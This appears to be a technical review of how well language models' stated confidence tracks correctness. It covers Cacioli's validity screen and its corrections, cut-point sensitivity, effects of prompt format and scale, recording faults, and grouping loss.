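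The check matters less to an operator who only wants to know whether a model is overconfident on average. A model that reports 0.95 on everything and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 35 points, and its inability to rank answers doesn't change that. Saturation can therefore also be a calibration failure, although Cacioli's April study called it "a validity failure rather than a calibration failure".

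The spread of the scores, which needs no labels, limits what this check can find. By Yates's result, the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers, μ₁ − μ₀, equals Cov(C,Y) / Var(Y). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ SD(C) / SD(Y).

If a model is right 80% of the time, SD(Y) is 0.4, so a standard deviation of 0.01 in its confidence limits the difference between its mean confidence on right and wrong answers to 2.5 percentage points. The difference can be small even when the spread is wide, and a model with a narrow spread can still rank its answers well. For example, a model that reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1.

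### The screen

A patient who answers "true" to every question on a personality test still gets a score on every scale, but the scores reflect the habit of answering "true". Clinical tests such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory therefore include validity scales, which psychologists check before they interpret the other scales. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* used a version of the inventory with 338 true-or-false questions and excluded patients whose answers were too inconsistent or too uniform.

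Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, applied the idea to language models that had to keep or withdraw each of their answers. The concept comes from personality testing, but Cacioli argues that the check assumes nothing about introspection, so it applies even if a model's decision to keep an answer is a trained policy and not a report about itself. If a model or a random number generator keeps 99% of answers whether they are right or wrong, its decisions can't help anyone find the wrong ones.

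That paper and two companions appeared in April 2026 and contained serious errors. In November Cacioli replaced all three with version 2 of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), which sorts labeled answers into a table by confidence and correctness. The table below does this for model B, counting scores of 0.90 or more as high.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 40 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60 |

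Two rates come from this table. L is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, here 40/100 = 0.40. Fp is the share of correct answers with low confidence, also 40/100 = 0.40. The contrast between them, which Cacioli labels RBS after a clinical scale, is

Fp − (1 − L) = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

Model B gives low confidence to 40% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A negative contrast means that a model gives low confidence to wrong answers more often than to correct ones, as it should.

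A signal is Invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50, or the contrast is above zero. The lower end of that measure's 95% confidence interval must also be above 0.90 for L, 0.40 for Fp, or zero for the contrast, so that chance is an unlikely explanation. If a rate crosses its threshold but its interval doesn't meet this requirement, the signal is Indeterminate. A signal is Valid only if it triggers none of these rules and the whole interval for the contrast is below zero. If it triggers no rule but the interval includes zero, it is also Indeterminate. Cacioli calculates each rate only from ten or more answers, and a signal with too few errors for the contrast is Uncertifiable unless another rule has already decided its verdict.

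Model B's contrast has an interval from about −0.33 to −0.06, so its confidence is Valid even though the model is overconfident by 35 points. "Valid" means only that confidence tracks correctness to some degree, not that the model is well calibrated.

Cacioli added the requirement for a negative contrast after simulating models whose behavior was known. A simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed as Valid about half of the time under the previous rules, but in only 2% to 3% of runs under the new ones. A model with a weak but real signal usually still passes. A simulated model that kept 90% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones passed in 77% of runs with 40 errors and 99% of runs with 150.

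### Twenty models that could keep or withdraw their answers

Cacioli tested 20 frontier models on 452 questions with two possible answers each. After every answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and keeping it counted as high confidence. Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The table shows five of the 20 models.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | Contrast | Verdict |
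|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.404 | 0.193 | −0.403 | Valid |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 0.857 | 0.026 | −0.117 | Valid |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.517 | 0.378 | −0.105 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.958 | 0.040 | −0.002 | Indeterminate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | 0.946 | too few errors | Invalid |

DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the 20 models, with only six wrong answers. It withdrew all six, but it also withdrew 95% of its correct answers (422), so an operator who accepted only the answers it kept would have had 24, all correct. The Invalid verdict is based on the number of correct answers it withdrew. Six errors are too few to tell whether R1 withdrew wrong answers more readily than right ones.

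R1 was also asked whether it would bet on each answer, and it did worse at this. It bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers. Its two responses often conflicted, as it both withdrew and bet on 37% of its correct answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. Both rates are above the threshold for L, but neither model made enough errors to satisfy the interval guard. The other two Indeterminate models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3 Flash, crossed no threshold. They withdrew wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, but chance could explain the difference.

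An ordinary test of the correlation between keeping an answer and being right would have identified the same five models. This follows from the requirement for a Valid verdict, so the screen is no better than that test at detecting an uninformative signal. The screen's advantage is that L and Fp show what went wrong. An operator might try a different question or threshold for a model that withdraws every answer, collect more errors for one that seems to keep every answer, and stop using the signal for one whose confidence has no visible relation to correctness.

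### Why the verdict depends on the cut point

Percentages must be converted to "high" or "low" to fit the table, and the choice of cut point can determine the verdict. Cacioli applied the screen to the verbalized confidence of 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The screen classified 24 of the 33 models as Invalid with a cut point of 50, but 28 or 29 as Valid with cut points from 90 to 95. The verdicts reversed again at 100.

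Model B's scores behave the same way.

| Cut point | L | Fp | Contrast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Invalid |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.16 | Valid |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Valid |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Invalid |

All of model B's scores lie between 0.60 and 0.95. Every answer counts as high confidence at a cut point of 0.50, and none does at 1.00, so neither cut point separates right answers from wrong ones. The Invalid verdicts are correct for those two cut points. Rejecting answers below 0.50 would remove nothing, but rejecting answers below 0.90 would remove 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones.

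AUROC doesn't have this problem because it uses every cut point. Each cut point gives one table and one point on a curve, as *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* explains for medical risk scores, and AUROC is the area under that curve. The contrast, with its sign reversed, is that point's height above the diagonal line that random scores would produce. Every such curve begins and ends on the diagonal. When scores crowd near 100, a cut point of 50 gives a point close to one end, so the contrast is near zero however high the curve rises in between.

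Confidence scores can therefore rank answers informatively even when the ceiling rate is high. The median model in Cacioli's MMLU data gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, but the average AUROC across models was 0.697. The models' scores still differed within the top of the scale or in the few answers below it. Gemma 3 1B reported exactly 100 on 96% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.498. Tied scores at the ceiling cannot rank the answers that share them, so counting identical scores is more informative than counting scores above 95%.

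Cacioli also screened data that other researchers had released for 11 models on 10 benchmarks. The confidence of one older model, Qwen1.5-7B-chat, varied little and did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The standard deviation of its confidence averaged about 0.01 within each benchmark, and its AUROC averaged 0.501. The model was classified as Invalid on all 10 benchmarks, at both 50 and 90.

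A model can also be rated Valid at a cut point near the top of the scale when its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95 on the MMLU questions with an AUROC of only 0.505. Trying several cut points makes such a result more likely, because a useless signal has several chances to pass. The guidelines in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warn against the same habit, since dividing a continuous measurement in two discards information and results can change with the dividing line. Cacioli recommends fixing one cut point in advance, ideally the threshold the operator will use.

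Splitting each model's scores at their own median is not a workable alternative when scores are tied, because the result depends on whether scores at the median count as high or low. Counting them as high made 31 of the 33 models Valid, while counting them as low made 28 Invalid.

A model can pass this test on a mixed set of questions and still have uninformative confidence in one subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) divided the MMLU questions into six groups. Average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, at 0.750, and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science, at 0.655 and 0.662. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on the applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. Most models' profiles were too unstable to interpret, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence intervals for these two groups were far apart.

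AUROC can also rise without a model getting better at noticing its errors. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70, but its confidence in the remaining errors was only about 3 points lower. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. By contrast, Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, and its confidence in the rest was 8 points lower.

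### What version 2 corrected

The most dramatic result in the April papers was that DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate when it was more confident. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, reported that R1's accuracy was 85% on all questions but only 11% on the tenth in which it was most confident. An operator who used R1's confidence to choose which answers to trust would have selected mostly wrong ones, and would have done better to ignore it.

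R1 had not behaved like that. The original test had 72 more questions, which took free-text answers and allowed R1 to decline. R1 declined 71 of them, but the test software recorded each refusal as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked it wrong. R1 had actually kept 24 answers, all correct. With the 71 false entries, only 25% of its 95 recorded kept answers appeared to be right, compared with 99% of the answers it had withdrawn. Without those entries, R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every level of confidence. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which introduced the test, had already attributed R1's low scores to mass withdrawal rather than a lack of ability.

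The grading of the free-text questions was also unreliable because it compared strings of characters, so it could reject a correct chemical formula over a subscript. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong across all 20 models, 83 were correct if a narrow set of differences in notation is allowed. Version 2 leaves these questions out of its main results.

A similar software error created a misleading spread in the first version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. The program that extracted confidence scores filled in 50 whenever it found no number, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. As a result, the model appeared to have the most variable confidence of all 33, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points and an AUROC of 0.530. Filling in 50 for 65% of the answers is enough to explain that spread, because the standard deviation would have been about 21 even if every genuine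 score had been 95. On the 518 usable answers with genuine scores, AUROC was 0.800, though these were not a random sample of the questions.

The claim that the screen could predict performance in deployment failed for a different reason. In April, Cacioli reported an average AUROC of 0.624 for Valid models and 0.357 for Invalid ones, and took this as evidence that the verdicts predict whether an operator can use confidence to filter answers. But both the verdicts and the AUROC came from the same decisions on the same questions. For a signal with two levels,

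AUROC = (1 − contrast) / 2,

so the contrast and the AUROC are the same measurement on different scales. The April AUROC also included the bets, which made the comparison slightly less than fully circular. The low average for Invalid models came mostly from R1's false entries, which gave it an AUROC of 0.031. The other two models in that group were at 0.522 and 0.518. Cacioli also withdrew a set of April results on the 11 older models, because nobody could reproduce them from the released data.

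### The April saturation study and the limits of the screen

These corrections affect the study of seven small models that supplied the ceiling rates discussed earlier. Cacioli had applied the April protocol to those models with a single cut point of 0.50, and all seven were Invalid. Cacioli also cited the circular comparison as evidence that the verdicts mattered in practice. But 24 of the 33 models in the MMLU data also fail at that cut point, and most of those 24 pass at a higher one, so the result is weak evidence about whether the small models' confidence is informative.

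In version 2, the April rule against having more than 95% of scores on one side of 0.50 only triggers a warning, because an accurate model can legitimately break it. The two small models that never reported confidence below 50% made well over 100 errors, so they would still be Invalid at 0.50 under the new rules. At least one other model, with an L of 0.949, would fall just short of the threshold for L.

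The small models' AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so some of them ranked their answers better than chance. Cacioli argued that this ranking came from the few answers below the ceiling and that a system cannot act on scores that are the same for 97% of inputs. An operator could still send the other 3% to a reviewer, but would miss most errors. The protocol does not affect the ceiling rates, which are counts of raw scores, or the finding that the models were overconfident as a group.

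Even in its corrected form, the screen cannot flag confidence in new answers, because it needs correctness labels. It also uses no new statistics. L and 1 − Fp are the standard false-positive and true-positive rates from diagnostic testing, and the contrast is Youden's J (1950) with its sign reversed. The thresholds date from April, but Cacioli settled the other rules on the same data that produced the verdicts and has not tested them on held-out keep-or-withdraw answers. The verdict that 15 models are Valid therefore describes only those models on that test. Verdicts can also change with the number of errors in the sample and with how a model has to express its confidence.

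An operator who already has labels can get most of the benefit by excluding refusals and software defaults, calculating AUROC with a confidence interval, and counting tied scores. If the interval includes 0.5, recalibration may correct the average confidence, but there is no evidence yet that wrong answers tend to get lower scores.

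## Whether the spread reflects the model or the way confidence was collected

When a short prompt asked for a percentage, the seven small models Cacioli tested gave about nine answers in ten a confidence of 95% or higher. These scores may partly reflect how confidence was collected. Changing the wording of the prompt, the scale it offers or the way software reads the reply can narrow or widen the distribution, even when the model stays the same.

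If a model gives high scores under any prompt, a flag raised in one system is a reason to distrust the model's confidence in other systems. If the prompt produced the high scores, a better prompt might remove them, and the flag is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

### Evidence that the model is responsible

Some evidence from inside the models indicates that the confidence they state is more than a guess made up on request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the origin of the stated number by altering internal activity at chosen points. It found that the model assesses its answer while writing it, stores the assessment just after the answer, and draws on it when the prompt asks for a number. This stored assessment explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

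*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located the components of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that inflate its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Between six and eight of the ten most important components were the same each time.

Stated confidence can also be fairly stable when the prompt is reworded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.986 after rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 after rewording the request for confidence. Changing the scale or vocabulary had less effect than adding verbal expressions of confidence, and stated confidence was less stable in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

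Karmakar and Chatterjee found that for four of their five small models, overconfidence on MMLU-Pro changed by less than 10 percentage points when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. For the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 60 points to 32. The 32-point figure comes from only one version of the question prompt, because the others produced too few readable scores, so the change of scale may not be the only cause of the fall.

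These studies mostly compare requests that resemble each other. Bigger changes in format have bigger effects.

### Words, abstentions and numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short logic stories. In a typical story, an object is in one of three boxes and the text rules out one or two of them. The location is certain if the text rules out two boxes, but the model should hedge if it rules out only one.

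In the 300 uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The numeric scoring was lenient, since only a 5 counted as certain. However, the numeric prompt did not have the model answer the question first, so the model may have given some of the 5s because it was certain that the story leaves the matter open.

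The researchers also found 20 internal features that push the model towards words such as "might" and "could". Amplifying these features threefold corrected about 94% of the wrong verbal replies tested and 30 of 82 wrong replies in the abstention format, but only one of 241 wrong scores. In those 241 cases, the model gave the number 5 an average probability of 95%. The researchers conclude that the model is certain by default and that a small set of features has to override this. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, because the default comes from the model but the format determines how often it shows. The study covers one small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

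Ghosh and colleagues found even less agreement between formats in five Qwen2.5 models. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

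Under the scoring rule, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so passing makes sense only when p is below two thirds. The models reported confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which implies an average gain of at least 0.7 points from answering, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions. An operator who saw only the confidence numbers would have found almost no variation, although the models' decisions varied a good deal.

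### The wording and the scale

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) describes the way a prompt asks for confidence as the main design choice in measuring it. Cacioli screened the study's data on 11 older models, which covered 17 prompting methods. With a cut point of 90, between 19% and 60% of model-benchmark pairs failed the screen, depending on the method. The models and benchmarks were the same throughout, so a failure under a single prompt is weak evidence against a model.

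Prompts often include worked examples, and a model may copy the confidence scores in them. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), examples that all carry the same score tend to confine the model's own scores to a narrow range, and examples with very high scores push them up. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence in every case and weakened its association with token probabilities.

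A prompt can also remove saturation by making the models fail at the task. Cacioli gave the seven small models a second prompt with ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Ceiling rates fell to near zero for most of them, so anyone monitoring only the scores would think the problem was fixed. But five of the models answered only 0.2% to 4.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% under the percentage prompt. For the other two, software could read only 31% and 14% of the replies.

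The prompt's wording may explain the collapse. The prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, but no instruction to answer the question. Many replies may have contained only a category. The result is therefore weak evidence about confidence categories in general.

The scale on which models report confidence also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. On a scale from 0 to 20, ECE was 0.02 to 0.04 lower for every model, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

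The shorter scale has only 21 values, each worth five points on the longer one. On the longer scale, 89% to 97% of the models' scores were already multiples of five, so the improvement can't come from finer distinctions. Dai and Wang suggest that models often give round numbers such as 95 and 100 because these are common in their training text.

They also raised the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. To compare these scores with ordinary ones, an operator has to convert them with (score − 60) / 40. If a model keeps reporting 95 on the new scale, its confidence converts to 0.875 instead of 0.95. The models' scores did not spread out over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered 12.4% of the ordinary scale and only 7.2% of the shortened one.

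They report accuracies of 62% to 78% on GSM8K, where OpenAI's o-series models scored about 96%, so a fault in prompting or grading may have affected their calibration figures. Grading doesn't affect the counts of how often the models reported each confidence score.

### Whose answer the model is rating

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave competing options lower total confidence when the options appeared as a user's answers. For individual MMLU options, presenting the option as the model's own answer rather than the user's raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true", 18 points when it was given as a percentage, and 27 points when it was given as a phrase.

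The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the effect was 8, 11 and 22 points under the three methods. Because the options were identical, their correctness was too, so the mean gap changed by the full difference in confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which reduced ECE on average under all three methods.

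Token probabilities have the same problem, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, recalculated the token probabilities of answers that five open models had already given on four datasets, placing different prompts before the same answers. Mean confidence was 0.149 when only the question came before the answer and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it. With the question alone, confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20.

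The answers and their labels were the same both times, so the shift from apparent underconfidence to overconfidence came from the choice of context. That choice also changed the ranking, raising average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. In the comparison with verbalized confidence, most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt and little from where the answer began. A difference in token confidence between two systems therefore means little unless both calculated it after the same text.

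### Coarse scores and the wrong probability

When a model uses few confidence values, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) measured this for nine models on three two-class tasks, which gave 25 usable pairs of model and dataset. Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values per pair, with a median of six. In the median pair, 58% of cases shared the most common value.

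Suppose 58% of answers have a confidence of 0.95 and another 30% have 0.90. The operator can accept 58% or 88% of the answers, but no threshold accepts exactly 70%. This limits control over the workload, but the scores can still be informative. Sun and colleagues also combined ten queries per case into a finer score with a median of 228 levels, then compared the two scores' error rates among accepted answers across all possible thresholds. The single stated score did better in 12 of the 25 pairs and the combined score in 10.

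They also report that stated confidence ranks cases well, but by this they mean that it separates the two classes, such as "yes" and "no". A model can do this by choosing the right class, even if its confidence never varies. GPT-5-nano, for example, had a single level of confidence in all three tasks and still scored 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1 on their measure. The comparison of error rates is better evidence that coarse confidence can help an operator find wrong answers.

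When the prompt asked for three decimal places, the separation between the classes got worse in all six pairs tested, falling from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. The number of distinct confidence values can therefore go up while the scores become less informative.

The study also corrects a common confusion in two-class tasks. A model's confidence c in its chosen answer is different from the probability s that the case belongs to the positive class, for example that a message is spam:

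s = c if the model chooses the positive class, and s = 1 − c if it chooses the negative one.

Suppose a model sorts 100 messages, calls 50 spam, and reports a confidence of 0.90 every time. It sorts 90 correctly, so it is calibrated. If software records the probability of spam instead, the scores for the 50 "not spam" answers become 0.10. The last row of the table shows what happens if an update changes the definition halfway through, with equal numbers of each answer before and after.

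| What the software records | Mean | Standard deviation | Apparent mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chosen answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of spam | 0.50 | 0.40 | −40 points |
| Half of each | 0.70 | 0.35 | −20 points |

The spread in the second row is large only because the model used both classes. The mean probability of spam should be compared with the share of messages that are spam, not with accuracy. Sun and colleagues argue that this mix-up is partly why stated confidence has a poor reputation. For checking overconfidence, though, confidence in the chosen answer is the right quantity, because accuracy is also about that answer.

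### Faults in recording

Software has to find the confidence score in each of the model's replies before anyone can calculate a mean. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read 98.8% of Mistral-7B's scores under one version of the prompt and 0.2% (one of 500) under another. Across all datasets and versions, the share ran up to 100%. They excluded any result with less than 80% readable scores and warned that one average for the model would have hidden the failures.

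Dropping the unreadable replies does little harm if they resemble the rest, but they may not. In Cacioli's study of small models, software failed to read the confidence for 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 70%, these failure rates leave

(0.70 × 0.812) / (0.70 × 0.812 + 0.30 × 0.899) = 67.8%

of the remaining answers correct. A calibrated model that reported 70% on every answer would then look about 2 points overconfident.

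Faulty grading can distort the results more. One of Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring rules looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. When models reasoned step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their measured accuracy was 10% to 20% under this rule. It was 47% to 71% under a rule that searched the same replies for the letter. With the first rule, even a well-calibrated model would have looked severely overconfident.

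Some software fills in a default when it can't find a score. Suppose a model reports 95% on all 100 of its answers, but software can't read ten of the replies and records 50% for them. The mean falls from 95% to

0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 50 = 90.5%,

and the standard deviation rises from zero to

(95 − 50) × √(0.10 × 0.90) = 13.5 percentage points.

That is about the spread of the 200 answers in the earlier example, so a model that never varied its confidence now appears to vary it a good deal. A flag that requires a standard deviation below 5 points would miss this model even if only two answers in 100 were defaults, which would give a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

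Defaults can also reverse the apparent direction of the error. GPT-oss-120B is a likely case. Its spread came mostly from defaults of 50, which were recorded for 980 of its 1,500 answers. It was right about 90% of the time, both on those answers and on the rest. If all of its genuine scores had been 95, it would have been slightly overconfident, but the recorded mean would have been about 66%, making it look underconfident by 24 points.

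### Results that do not carry over

In a second test by Cacioli, the 20 models that had kept or withdrawn their answers gave percentages for their confidence in answers to MMLU questions. How well a model's decisions tracked correctness in the first test did not predict how well its percentages tracked correctness in the second. The rank correlation between the two was −0.07 with one sample of MMLU questions and +0.07 with another.

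DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking had failed or nearly failed the first test, but their percentages had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed the first test, but their percentages had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58.

The two tests used different questions and formats, so the format may not be the only cause. Many models also made few errors in the first test, which makes its results imprecise and would weaken any correlation. The percentages themselves were consistent, as the models' AUROCs on the two MMLU samples had a correlation of 0.88. Differences between models can therefore be real and repeatable under one procedure but not predict results under another.

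### What to hold fixed before comparing two distributions

To compare two models by the mean and spread of their confidence, an operator should give both the same questions, the same confidence scale, and the same prompts for the answer and the confidence, including any example scores. The prompts should present the answer as the model's own for both models or as the user's for both. The recorded number must mean the same thing for both models, and any token probabilities must be measured after the same text. The operator should also read the replies with the same software, exclude default scores and refusals, and report how many scores are missing.

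To compare one model over time, the operator should also keep its version and settings fixed, unless the purpose is to test an update. If several things have changed at once, rerunning the old procedure can separate their effects. Suppose the standard deviation fell from 0.13 to 0.04 in a month when the prompt changed and users began asking different questions. The operator can give the same model a sample of the new questions with the old prompt. If the standard deviation returns to 0.13, the new prompt narrowed the scores, and if it stays at 0.04, the new questions did. This test needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident.

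## Errors that remain when mean confidence equals accuracy

A model whose mean confidence equals its accuracy on labeled data is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, but the operator may still have no good way to tell which answers to trust. A model can have several serious faults even when its mean gap is zero, and some of these can remain when its ECE is also zero.

### Errors that cancel out

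Model C reports the same 200 scores as models A and B and gets 170 answers right.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 80% | +15 points |
| 0.85 | 60 | 52 | 86.7% | −1.7 points |
| 0.60 | 40 | 38 | 95% | −35 points |

Accuracy and mean confidence are both 85%, so the mean gap is zero. Overconfidence in the first group cancels out underconfidence in the other two. ECE ignores the signs of the gaps and reveals the problem:

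ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.017 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.15.

Model C also makes a worse error, because its least confident answers are correct most often. The average of confidence times correctness is (80 × 0.95 + 52 × 0.85 + 38 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.715, so the covariance is 0.715 − 0.85² = −0.0075. Dividing by the variance of confidence, 0.0175, gives a slope of −0.43, compared with 1 for a calibrated model.

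An operator who accepts every answer with confidence 0.95 lets through 20 of the 30 errors. Reviewing the 40 answers with confidence 0.60 finds two errors, while reviewing 40 answers at random would find six on average. The AUROC is 0.38. The Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.1275 for a model with the same accuracy that reports 0.85 on every answer.

Errors can also cancel out when the scores rank the groups correctly. If a model with these scores got 90, 50 and 30 right in the three groups, the mean gap would again be zero, but ECE would be 0.06 and the slope +0.43. The only problem would be that the scores are too far apart, and changing them to 0.90, 0.83 and 0.75 would calibrate them and keep the ranking. No such correction exists for Model C. The best correction that never reverses the order of two scores gives every answer 0.85, which is calibrated but useless for sorting answers.

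Whether errors cancel out can depend on the mix of questions in a test. On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, the models were overconfident by 24.6 points at a margin of one year and underconfident by 11.5 points at 20 years. A test with 32% one-year questions and 68% 20-year questions would have a mean gap between confidence and accuracy of about zero, even though the average size of the error, ignoring direction, would be nearly 16 points.

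*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three people's answers to an exam question about happiness with the writers' ages (17, 28 and 45) and genders. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%), but across four versions of the prompt, its confidence had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.015). It misattributed the 17-year-old's formal, hedged answer half of the time, compared with 30% for the other two answers.

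Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.27. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they contradict stereotypes about age. The results are good evidence that models can be more confident when they are wrong on misleading questions, but not evidence of how often this happens.

Reversing the scores to correct an inverted ranking is risky because the direction can change with the model's settings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. A high log-probability for the answer indicated correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

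### Subgroups that share a score

ECE can also be zero when the errors are easy to predict. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.8 on every answer and is right 80% of the time, but is wrong only when it confuses minutes with hours. Anyone who knew about the confusion could pick out every wrong answer, but the model's confidence scores cannot be used to do this because they are the same for right and wrong answers, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

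They explain this by splitting the expected squared error into three parts. Let Z be everything known about a question and its answer, p(Z) the probability that the answer is right given all of that, and q(C) the accuracy at confidence C. If an operator replaces each score C with a rescaled score r(C), then

E[(Y − r(C))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(p(Z) | C)] + E[(r(C) − q(C))²].

The first term is outcome noise, which nobody could predict even with all the available information. The second is variation in the chance of being right among answers with the same score. The third is mapping error, the squared distance between the rescaled score and the actual accuracy at that level of confidence.

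Suppose the model in the example had reported 0.9. Its squared error would be 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Rescaling 0.9 to 0.8 removes the mapping error of 0.01 and leaves 0.16. If Z shows which answers involve the confusion, there is no outcome noise, so the remaining 0.16 is all hidden information. Rescaling cannot reduce it, because answers that had the same score before rescaling still have the same score afterwards.

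The same split applies to the earlier models. Mapping error accounts for about 0.036 of Model C's Brier score of 0.16. Model A has no mapping error, so its whole score of 0.11 comes from noise and hidden information. An operator cannot determine from the scores and labels how much comes from each. If it is all noise, no better confidence score is possible, but if it is mostly hidden information, a few facts about the questions could greatly improve the sorting.

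Researchers call the hidden part grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) developed ways to estimate it for neural networks and showed that sorting scores into bins inflates it, because a bin can mix answers with different scores. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models, whose calibration varied with the popularity of the subject. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the confidence score. A model that is calibrated on the whole set is overconfident on the subset of questions it gets wrong.

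RADAR, a framework from Dey and colleagues, covers repairing scores, deciding whether to adopt the repair, and looking for errors that remain. The repair starts with a probe, a small predictor trained on labeled answers to estimate correctness from the model's internal activity and other inputs. The operator runs the probe on new, unlabeled questions and fits an order-preserving curve that maps the original scores to the probe's predictions. In six tests with shifted data, this reduced squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a curve fitted to the old labels. Using the probe's predictions directly did better in all six.

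They also compared the two approaches on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and science questions from ARC. Using a rescaled single score instead of a richer predictor raised squared error by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models on BoolQ, but clearly raised it for only one of the four on ARC. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the error on BoolQ and slightly lowered it on ARC. The single score therefore often leaves out useful information, but richer inputs don't always help.

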